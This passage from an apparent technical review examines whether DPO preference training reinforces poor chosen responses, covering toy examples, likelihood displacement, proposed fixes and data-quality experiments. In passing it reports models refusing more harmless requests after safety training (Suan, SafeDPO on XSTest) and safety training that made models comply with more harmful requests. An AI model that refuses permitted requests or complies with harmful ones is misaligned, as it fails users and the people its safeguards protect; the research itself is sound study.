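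*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, a 2023 paper on an alternative to DPO and IPO, makes the general point that those two losses control the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far either probability strays from the reference model. The data almost never supply enough constraints to single out one optimal model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar three-response example in an appendix, where one response never appears in the data and infinitely many models minimise the IPO loss. They prove that the minimum is unique if the data cover every response the reference model can produce, but no dataset of long texts comes close to covering them all.

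A theorem by Pan and colleagues states that a DPO step does not change the probability of a good response that is missing from the data, which seems to contradict example B. Their proof lets each response's log ratio change independently and does not rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, the good response's logit stays fixed, but its probability changes because the other logits move. Their practical conclusion still holds that DPO has no direct signal to promote the good response without comparisons that include it.

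### The same pairs through a reward model

These examples count as a failure of DPO only if RLHF does better on the same data. A reward model as simple as the language model above has one freely adjustable score for each response, all starting at 0. Each step of training on the usual reward-model loss raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount.

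In example A, the scores of A and B rise together while C's score falls twice as fast. The exact RLHF solution multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(score/β), then normalises. A and B have equal scores, so their odds stay at 6:1, and C's probability goes to zero. In example B, training might bring the poor response's score to 0.2 and the worse one's to −0.2, while the good response stays at 0 because no pair includes it. With β = 0.1, the RLHF solution then gives the good response a probability of 0.39, the poor one 0.57 and the worse one 0.04, the same as under DPO.

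The match holds at every training step. DPO's gradient changes each logit by an amount proportional to β, and the implicit reward is β times the change in the logit. So if the reward model's learning rate is β² times DPO's, the differences between its scores always equal the differences between DPO's implicit rewards. Stopping both at the same step therefore gives the same language model.

Two proofs support this equivalence beyond the examples. Kang shows that DPO produces the same sequence of models as RLHF if it is optimised exactly over models that correspond to the same set of rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimal model even when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as finite rewards minimise the reward-model loss. In Examples A and B, each recorded preference goes only one way, so the best-fitting rewards are infinite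 and that condition is not met. The two methods are equivalent there because their training steps match.

So an explicit reward model does not by itself protect against poor chosen responses. If RLHF does better in practice, the advantage must come from something these examples leave out. One possibility is a penalty that keeps the scores small. This would help in example B, because training would stop before the good response lost much probability, but in example A training would still treat A and B alike. Another possibility is that a trained reward model generalises from other data and gives the unseen good response a high score, which experiments would need to test.

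### A formula for the trained model

Pan and colleagues derive the DPO solution directly from the data, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. For a given prompt, let π_w(y) be the probability that y is the chosen response in a randomly drawn pair, and π_l(y) the probability that it is the rejected one. Their Theorem 4.3 says that the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

π_DPO(y) ∝ ( π_w(y) / π_l(y) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y).

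DPO increases a response's weight if the response appears more often as chosen than as rejected. The judge's score affects the weight only by changing those frequencies. DPO raises the ratio of the two frequencies to the power 1/β, so with β = 0.1, if a response appears twice as often among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, its weight is multiplied by 1,024.

Pan and colleagues highlight the special case where β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. Then π_l equals π_ref, and the formula reduces to π_DPO = π_w. The trained model reproduces the distribution of chosen responses, whether good or poor. They conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve.

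The theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are independent draws. This is a strong assumption, because the label comes from comparing the two. If the rejected response is excellent, the chosen one probably is too. Suppose a dataset compares only two responses, the first wins 80% of the time, the reference model is uniform and β = 1. The true minimum of the DPO loss reproduces the 80% win rate, giving odds of 4:1. The formula instead uses the ratio of how often each response is chosen to how often it is rejected. This is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the first response and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the second, giving odds of 16:1. Independence fails here because a response is never paired with itself, and the formula doubles the reward gap.

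Example A does satisfy the assumption, since the rejected response is always C. The formula then divides by zero for A and B, which are never rejected. If both had the same tiny chance of appearing as the rejected response, their ratios would be equal, and their odds would stay at 6:1. For the good response in example B, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the formula does not determine its probability.

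### What changes when responses share features

A real language model uses the same parameters for all responses instead of a separate logit for each, so a training step that makes one response more likely also affects similar responses. This can completely change the result of example B, depending on which response the good one resembles.

Suppose again that training raises the poor response's logit by 2 and lowers the worse one's by 2. In the simplest case, the good response's logit doesn't change. If the good and poor responses are both polite and the worse one is rude, the good response's logit might rise along with the poor one's. If instead the good response is long and detailed, like the worse one, its logit might fall.

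| Logit of the good response | Good, unseen | Poor, chosen | Worse, rejected | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 4.1 |
| Rises with the poor response | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 7.6 |
| Falls with the worse response | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 1.6 |

The DPO loss is the same in all three rows, so the same poor chosen response can lead to a much better or a much worse model, depending on how the network generalises. Training the model to prefer a poor response over a worse one helps if it teaches a feature that good responses also have.

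In example A, shared features can also separate response A from response B. If the model can adjust only the weight it gives to accuracy, and the accuracy of A, B and C is 0.9, 0.1 and 0, both pairs increase this weight, which raises A's logit nine times as much as B's. When the weight reaches 5, A has a probability of 99%, and B's has fallen from 10% to 0.3% even though B won its only comparison. A feature such as length could have the opposite effect if the poor response were longer than the good one.

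A network can use features to recover some information about the gap, even when the dataset labels each pair only once. If accurate responses beat inaccurate ones in 95% of pairs across thousands of prompts, the best-fitting weight for accuracy is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If polite responses win only 60% of pairs that are otherwise evenly matched, the weight for politeness is about 0.4. The network has in effect seen many noisy judgements of the same feature, although no pair repeats. Premise 1 is still true of the loss on each pair, but a network trained on a whole dataset may learn more about quality than any one pair contains. It still cannot learn the level, because a feature that both responses share cancels from the comparison.

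Fisch and colleagues analyse a case in which sharing does harm, using a bag-of-words model, which scores a response only by how often each word occurs. They prove that training on one pair of equally long responses steadily lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability. Training shifts probability towards strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

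For example, a vocabulary might consist of five words, "the", "answer", "is", "four" and "five", which all start with equal probability. The chosen response is "the answer is four" and the rejected one is "the answer is five". They differ only in the last word, so training can only raise the logit of "four" and lower that of "five". After "four" rises by 2 and "five" falls by 2, three four-word strings have the following probabilities.

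| String | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| the answer is four | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |
| the answer is five | 0.0016 | 0.00001 |
| four four four four | 0.0016 | 0.24 |

The probability of the chosen response rises a little at first, then falls below its starting value. The model now ranks the chosen response above the rejected one by a wide margin, and the loss has fallen, but about a quarter of the model's responses are "four four four four", and nearly all the rest are nonsense too. This failure doesn't depend on the quality of the chosen response, since "the answer is four" could be the best possible answer. Fisch and colleagues find that the chosen response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar, so in this model, pairs whose responses differ by only a few words are at greatest risk.

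## Whether chosen responses become more probable at all

In many experiments, chosen responses become less probable during training even as the DPO loss falls. This conflicts with premise 3, that good and poor chosen responses both become more probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and define it as a fall in the average log probability of the chosen responses over a training run that reduced the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

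### The loss leaves absolute probabilities open

The table below uses the earlier example's pair, with β = 0.1. In the last four rows, the chosen response is 2.5 times as probable as the rejected one. The DPO loss depends only on this ratio and the same ratio under the reference model, so it is the same in all four rows.

| Stage | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
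| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.693 |
| Trained model 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.616 |
| Trained model 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.616 |
| Trained model 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.616 |
| Trained model 4 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.993 | 0.616 |

In the last row the chosen response has lost 95% of its probability, and nearly everything the model writes comes from outside the pair.

Adding the same constant to both log probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. A constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt is harmless, but this one applies only to the two responses in the pair, so the probabilities of other responses must change to compensate. Guo and colleagues point out that after SFT both responses are far more probable than meaningless text,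 so their probabilities can fall a long way. Training can lower both through forgetting. Once the gap between them is wide, the gradient weight is close to zero and training no longer pushes them back up.

### Why training lowers both responses

Underdetermination permits a fall but does not explain why one happens. With a separate logit for each response, as in the earlier examples, a training step on a single pair always makes the chosen response more probable. Real models share parameters between responses, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive what follows from that. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l) with respect to the model's parameters. DPO gives both the same weight, so a small step changes the log probabilities in proportion to

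chosen: ‖s_w‖² − s_w · s_l

rejected: s_w · s_l − ‖s_l‖²

The chosen response loses probability when s_w · s_l is larger than ‖s_w‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. If the chosen and rejected gradients have lengths 1 and 2 respectively, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the chosen response's log probability falls by 0.2 units and the rejected response's by 2.8. The gap widens by 2.6, so the loss still falls.

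Chen and colleagues report that the two gradients are typically positively correlated in practice. Morimura and colleagues assumed the gradients were nearly orthogonal when they argued that the quality of chosen responses matters most. If the gradients are orthogonal, the chosen response always becomes more probable. Whether a poor chosen response becomes more or less probable depends on how its gradient compares with the rejected response's, not directly on a judge's score. Its quality matters only to the extent that it affects that comparison.

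Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the vectors that a model uses to represent words. In a toy version with invented numbers, each word has a single number for how strongly it expresses negation. Training the model to prefer "No" (1) to "Never" (2) shifts its internal state by 1 − 2 = −1, away from negation. Each word's logit then changes by its own number times −1.

| Word | Negation | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
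|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 1 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Never (rejected) | 2 | −2 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Yes | −1 | +1 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

"No" is now more than five times as probable as "Never", up from twice, but the model's commonest answer is "Yes".

Another explanation accounts only for a fall in the average log probability of chosen responses. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument that Rafailov and other colleagues made in 2024. If the reference model already reproduces the distribution of chosen responses, as SFT on those responses encourages, then the average change in their log probability equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, even if some of the responses become more probable. For example, if training changes the probabilities of two equally common chosen responses from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the average log probability falls by 0.51, although one response has become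 nearly twice as probable. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not undergone SFT, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

### What the experiments measured

According to *MaPPO*, some of the early evidence that DPO often lowers the probability of chosen responses came from the analysis and experiments in *Smaug*, a 2024 paper by Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues. Pal and colleagues suspected that the drop was caused by pairs whose two responses differ by only a few edits.

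Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur without long responses or large datasets. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt asking whether it agrees with a statement, using one-word responses. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
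| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yeah", "yes", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

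The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" hardly changed the answer a user would get, even though it produced the largest fall in the table.

For full-length responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, with the same form as Chen and colleagues' condition. It sums the model's internal representations at each token, separately for the chosen and rejected responses, then takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained three models on separate subsets of 512 pairs. The probability of the chosen responses fell further in subsets with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest scores. Pal and colleagues' measure, the number of edits between the two responses, did not predict the fall.

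Premise 3 therefore holds for only some pairs in UltraFeedback. In the high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, so relative length may affect whether training reinforces a chosen response.

Other experiments found that chosen responses lost probability across whole datasets. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained the small model Qwen 0.5B on 1% of the binarized UltraFeedback dataset for 100 passes. The log probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell, with the rejected ones falling faster, and the pair's combined probability fell too. Training on so few pairs for so many passes probably exaggerates the effect, but Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, also found that chosen responses lost probability when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback for a single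 pass.

Whether chosen responses become more or less probable can also change during a run. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked 100 held-out pairs from each of four datasets and found that DPO first behaved like a method designed to raise the probability of chosen responses, then like one designed to lower it. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model that handles images and text, where the implicit reward of chosen responses rose briefly and then declined steadily. A short run may satisfy premise 3 even if a longer one does not.

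### Where the lost probability goes

Some of the probability goes to whatever the model already favoured. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, which a small calculation can illustrate. Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a gradient step lowers the log probability of the third. The step also raises the logits of the other two in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second word becomes less probable even though the step didn't target it, and the first gains all the probability that the other two lose.

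In the earlier three-response examples, the upward push on the chosen response cancelled this effect because both responses were options in the same choice. In real text, the two responses diverge at some word, and the model then chooses the next word in a different context for each response, so the push no longer cancels the effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M, a small model trained on human preference judgements, where chosen and rejected responses both lost probability while high-confidence outputs gained it.

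In a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, training meant solely to make models refuse harmful requests made them refuse less often. The researchers sampled two responses per request from each of two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had a judge model label each response as a refusal or non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama.

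For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and much of the probability shifted to responses that complied with the requests. The chosen responses were good by the experiment's standard, and DPO harmed the models by failing to reinforce them. This harm therefore does not support the critics' claim about poor chosen responses.

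Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found displacement alongside the opposite side effect, excessive refusal. They trained models from eight families on a safety dataset. The models had only had SFT on general instructions, so most of their alignment was still to be done. DPO made them much safer, but they also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse responses. In Gemma-2, the model for which the paper plots likelihoods, the chosen responses became markedly less probable. A fall in the probability of chosen responses therefore does not by itself indicate whether a model will refuse too little or too much.

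### Losing a string without losing its style

A chosen response that has become less probable has not literally been "indiscriminately reinforced". But the probability of a long response is the probability of one exact string of tokens, and a model can stop producing that string while still writing in the same way.

Im and colleagues found that a few tokens cause much of the fall in chosen responses' probability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest fall in a response was typically about 10. A fall of 10 in one token's log probability makes the response about 22,000 times less probable, even if every other token's probability stays the same. The model might write nearly the same text with a different word at that point. Im and colleagues use this to explain how DPO can improve a model's responses while lowering the probability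 of the chosen ones.

The refusal experiment offers evidence that a type of response can become more common even when the chosen examples of it become less probable. Razin and colleagues trained the two models separately on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. The chosen responses, which were poor by the experiment's standard, became less probable, but the refusal rate also dropped, so non-refusals as a group became more common. Critics predict this kind of harm, but it can't be attributed to poor chosen responses alone, because training on pairs of two refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

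The reply is weaker for tasks that depend on exact tokens, such as calculations, where one changed digit can make the answer wrong, than for essays, which a changed adjective rarely spoils. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

### Cures, and what they do to poor chosen responses

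The simplest fix is to add an SFT term on chosen responses to the DPO loss, as NVIDIA's developers did. DPOP, by Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty when a chosen response falls below its reference probability. Cho and colleagues replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its trained and reference probabilities. The mixture cannot reach zero, so lowering the rejected response's probability eventually does little to reduce the loss. They prove that, with an even mixture and one pair, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability as long as each step reduces the loss.

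Guo and colleagues address underdetermination directly. They rewrite the DPO loss as a term that rewards preferred responses and a term that keeps the model near the reference model, and show that ordinary DPO computes the second term only on the responses in the data. Their method, PRO, treats all other responses as one extra response, which has the probability remaining after the labelled responses are counted. At the optimum, preferred responses become more probable relative to the unseen ones, and dispreferred responses become less probable.

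Im and colleagues proposed N-DPO, which penalises changes in the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses, after adjusting for length. They compared it with DPO and two of the earlier fixes on UltraFeedback, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
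| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

DPO improved all three models, and the two fixes that directly raise or protect the probability of chosen responses did worse than DPO on all three. Cho and colleagues got a different result with Qwen2.5-0.5B on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, where DPO scored 25.3, DPO with an SFT term 26.0, DPOP 26.5 and their own method 27.2. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that making the better responses more likely does not consistently improve performance.

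These fixes are a problem for anyone who criticises DPO both for making chosen responses less probable and for favouring low-quality ones. A method that reliably makes chosen responses more probable does so for the poor ones too, so fixing displacement makes premise 3 true. Viano and colleagues observe that, without ratings, it is unclear whether a fall in the probability of chosen responses is good or bad.

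D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this directly with two methods. APO-zero makes chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, while APO-down makes both less probable, especially the rejected ones. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method and measured the change in its score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the change for the best of 18 checkpoints, in percentage points.

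| Source of chosen responses | APO-zero | DPO | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, mostly from weaker models | +0.80 | +1.10 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of the model's own responses | +7.65 | +0.55 | −1.05 |

The methods rank in the same order when results are averaged over all the checkpoints. Where most chosen responses came from weaker models, the best method was the one that made those responses less probable. This supports the critics' worry that reinforcing poor chosen responses would be harmful, but it also suggests that displacement accidentally gives DPO some protection against them. Displacement also wastes good chosen responses, as the second row shows.

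The datasets in this comparison differ in more than quality, and the comparison groups responses by the model that wrote them. A direct test of premise 3 would track high-scoring and low-scoring chosen responses separately. None of these experiments does this, although UltraFeedback already contains the scores. Zhang and colleagues tracked only rejected responses.

The nearest substitutes use safety as the fixed standard. Razin and colleagues found displacement both when the chosen responses were refusals and when they were not. Cherednichenko and Klypa also tested SafeDPO, a DPO variant that swaps the chosen and rejected responses if only the rejected one is labelled safe, and discards the pair if neither is. Every remaining chosen response is safe, yet in Gemma-2 they lost probability under SafeDPO, as they did under DPO. Judged by safety alone, both good and poor chosen responses can lose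 probability, which fits the weak form of the claim but contradicts premise 3.

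## Whether worse chosen responses produce a worse model

Researchers can test premise 4, that the model comes to write worse responses, by training copies of one model on datasets whose chosen responses differ in quality, then comparing what the copies write.

Pan and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments of this kind. They started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had undergone SFT but no preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. For each prompt, they gathered five responses, some from existing datasets and some from Mistral models. They scored the responses with a reward model and sorted them into five tiers: best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO with β = 0.1 on various combinations of tiers and averaged the results over three random seeds.

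### Raising the chosen response tier by tier

In one series of datasets, the rejected response always came from the worst of five tiers, and the chosen response came from one of the other four. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction-following.

| Chosen tier | UltraFeedback, win rate | UltraFeedback, IFEval | Open Assistant 2, win rate | Open Assistant 2, IFEval |
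|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.7% | 74.3% | 12.7% | 74.3% |
| Low | 25.8% | 76.5% | 15.2% | 66.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 75.8% | 17.0% | 70.4% |
| High | 30.9% | 77.0% | 17.4% | 70.2% |
| Best | 36.5% | 77.4% | 20.9% | 72.3% |

On both datasets, the win rate rose with each step up in the quality of the chosen responses. This supports the milder meaning of premise 4, that worse chosen responses produce a worse model than better ones do. But DPO on even the lowest tier, the fourth-best of five responses, raised the win rate above the SFT model's, and doubled it on UltraFeedback, which counts against the strong form of the claim. However, this tier is low only relative to the other responses to the same prompt, and its responses may still have been better than what the SFT model wrote.

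The IFEval scores on Open Assistant 2 are the best evidence for the strong form in these experiments. With low-tier chosen responses, accuracy fell from 74.3% before training to 66.5%, so training made the model worse at following instructions. The dataset explains part of the fall, since accuracy dropped to 72.3% even with the best tier. The remaining 5.8 points seem to come from the quality of the chosen responses. They probably don't come from the low-tier and worst-tier responses being too close in score to teach the model much, because accuracy was 72.1% when Pan and colleagues paired the best tier with the high tier, which were also close.

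The same harm did not appear on UltraFeedback, where IFEval accuracy rose with every chosen tier. On Open Assistant 2, it did not extend to every skill. With low-tier chosen responses, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.8% to 77.5%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. Poor chosen responses can evidently train a model to write answers that a judge prefers while making it worse at following the user's instructions.

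These results rely on a reward model to measure quality. To defend this choice, Pan and colleagues compared the reward model with a language-model judge on 10,000 prompts for which the two ranked the responses differently. DPO worked better on the data that the reward model selected.

### Separating the level from the gap

Raising the chosen tier while keeping the rejected tier fixed also widens the gap between them. On UltraFeedback, the average gap in reward-model score grew from 3.6 with the low chosen tier to 7.6 with the best. The higher win rate might therefore come from the wider gap rather than from better chosen responses.

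A second series, in which the chosen response was always the best one, helps to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. As the rejected tier went from high down to worst, the win rate on UltraFeedback rose from 33.6% to 34.2%, 34.5% and then 36.5%. The last step, from low-tier to worst rejected responses, widened the gap from 4.0 to 7.6 and added 2.0 points. When the rejected responses were the worst ones, replacing low-tier chosen responses with the best ones widened the gap by about as much but added 10.7 points. On Open Assistant 2, the rejected tier made little consistent difference.

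Pan and colleagues then built datasets from UltraFeedback that held the gap roughly constant. The scores come from the reward model, and only the differences between them are meaningful.

| Dataset | Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, better chosen responses | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Large gap, worse chosen responses | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Small gap, better chosen responses | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
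| Small gap, worse chosen responses | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Better chosen responses added 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected responses was large and 7.1 when it was small. Models trained on the large-gap datasets scored 3.0 to 4.6 points higher than those trained on the small-gap ones, but the large-gap datasets also had somewhat better chosen responses, which may account for part of the difference. When Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected responses, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8.

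The absolute quality of the chosen responses therefore strongly affects the trained model, although the DPO loss has no term for it. Training on the worst dataset in the table still raised the model's win rate well above its initial 12.7%, but lowered its IFEval accuracy by 2 points.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* found no such consistent advantage, but Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback datasets were about 20 times larger, which may explain the difference. *AIR* (2025), another study that varied the gap and the level separately, also favours chosen responses with higher absolute scores, combined with moderate gaps. The result was the same whether Llama-3.1-70B or Qwen-2.5-72B scored the responses.

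Poor chosen responses also limited the benefit of on-policy data. For 10% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues sampled eight responses from the SFT model and took the one the reward model scored highest. If it beat the existing chosen response, it became the chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the rest of the dataset had high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when it had low-quality ones.

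### Choosing among a model's own samples

In Pan and colleagues' main experiments, other models wrote the responses, so the tiers could differ in style as well as quality. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, avoided this by building every pair from samples from the model being trained. They drew 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's scores. They then picked the responses with the lowest and highest scores and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of four models. The table gives the length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8% before this training.

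| Rejected | Chosen: μ − 2σ | μ − σ | μ | μ + σ | μ + 2σ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25.4% | 32.2% | 37.7% | 39.2% | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| μ − 2σ | | 29.6% | 38.8% | 44.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| μ − σ | | | 31.3% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 47.8% |
| μ | | | | 36.0% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| μ + σ | | | | | 34.6% | 38.1% |
| μ + 2σ | | | | | | 25.9% |

Along each row, the rejected response stays the same and the chosen response improves. The win rate nearly always rises, then levels off at μ + 2σ. Along each diagonal, both responses improve while the gap between them stays constant. With a gap of 2σ, the win rate rises from 38.8% to 43.7% to 47.8%. The two models with only basic SFT show the same pattern, but Mistral-7B-Instruct did best with the middle pair, at 29.6%, and fell to 26.8% with the highest-scoring pair.

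None of the pairings made a model clearly worse. Of the 84 models, 83 had a higher win rate after training. The exception was Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on the two worst responses, whose win rate went from 17.6% to 17.5%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a response at μ − 2σ is worse than about 98% of what the model writes, yet training on it as the chosen response did no measurable harm.

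But good chosen responses did not guarantee a good model. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer its highest-scoring response to one at μ + 2σ raised its win rate by only about 2 points, about as much as with the two poorest responses. The training loss stopped falling early, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model could not distinguish such similar responses. So the quality of the chosen response and its contrast with the rejected one both matter. Even the smallest gaps that Pan and colleagues tested may have been wide enough that contrast did not limit performance.

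A very wide gap in scores did not help either. Developers often sample several responses and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave win rates of 45.2%, 46.9%, 43.0% and 42.0% with 5, 20, 60 and 400 samples per prompt, although the training loss fell lower with more samples. As the number of samples n grows, the highest and lowest scores move further from the mean, to a distance of roughly σ√(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Xiao and colleagues argue that the lowest-scoring responses become outliers, which the model learns to reject without learning much that applies elsewhere. They instead take the rejected response from five samples and the chosen one from the whole set. With this method, the models mostly kept improving as the number of samples grew to 200.

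Xiao and colleagues also argue that a wide gap in score saturates the DPO loss. But the loss is calculated from implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores, so this happens only if a large gap in quality leads the model to learn a large gap in implicit reward, as *Instruction Quality Matters* assumes. Even then, saturation would depend on the gap between the responses and not on how good they are, so a poor response that easily beat a terrible one would saturate the loss as much as an excellent response that easily beat a mediocre one.

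### Selecting pairs by the gap alone

Some selection methods prefer pairs with a large gap in reward-model score. Others prefer pairs with a small gap in implicit reward, because the model has not yet learned to tell those responses apart. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that the two rules can conflict. If both gaps are large, the first rule keeps the pair and the second discards it.

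They combine the rules. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the implicit reward gap equals the true reward gap, so the distance still to cover indicates how much a pair can teach:

alignment potential = | r(y_w) − r(y_l) | − | r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) |.

Huang and colleagues kept the top 40% of pairs under several metrics and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on each selection. The pairs with the highest alignment potential, which is the reward gap minus the implicit gap, gave the best results. A pair with a reward gap of 3 and an implicit gap of 0.5 has an alignment potential of 2.5, which falls to 0.2 once training has raised the implicit gap to 2.8.

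The formula does not include the absolute quality of the chosen responses, so a developer can get a better model by selecting pairs more carefully without checking whether the chosen responses are good. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that absolute quality has the larger effect, but it means that an improvement from "better data" need not come from better chosen responses.

The absolute values in the formula guard against bad labels. In one pair, the reward model's score was 6.2 points higher for a wrong answer than for the correct one, while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the correct answer. The pair scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, but without the absolute values it would score 11.7 and look extremely useful.

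*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of the pairs in popular preference datasets, a reward model scored the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. Some poor chosen responses may therefore be no better than the responses they were preferred to. The problem with these pairs is that the ranking may be wrong, rather than that the method ignores absolute scores, so a direct alignment method could in principle avoid it with better labels.

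### Pairs in which both responses are unsafe

Safety labels provide a fixed standard, because a response can be unsafe regardless of the alternative. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used safety dataset in which the chosen response is only the safer of the two. They used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and it classified 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. They trained models only on pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, so their results do not show how the other pairs would have affected the models.

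Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test in *SafeDPO*. They used a version of the dataset with about 27,000 training examples, each labelled for which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each response is safe. Starting from the same SFT model, they ran DPO on three sets of pairs: pairs with the more helpful response as the chosen one, the same pairs after removing any with an unsafe chosen response, and pairs with the safer response as the chosen one. They compared these with SafeDPO, which reorders or discards pairs so that every chosen response is safe.

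The table gives the share of responses rated harmless. A model trained to score harmfulness rated the responses to the dataset's own test prompts, and GPT-5.1 rated the responses to XSTest's unsafe prompts. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model being tested wholly or partly refused.

| Training | Harmless, test prompts | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused |
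|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 45.3% | | |
| DPO, ordered by helpfulness | 36.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without unsafe chosen responses | 48.9% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, ordered by safety | 73.0% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 96.0% | 100% | 12.4% |

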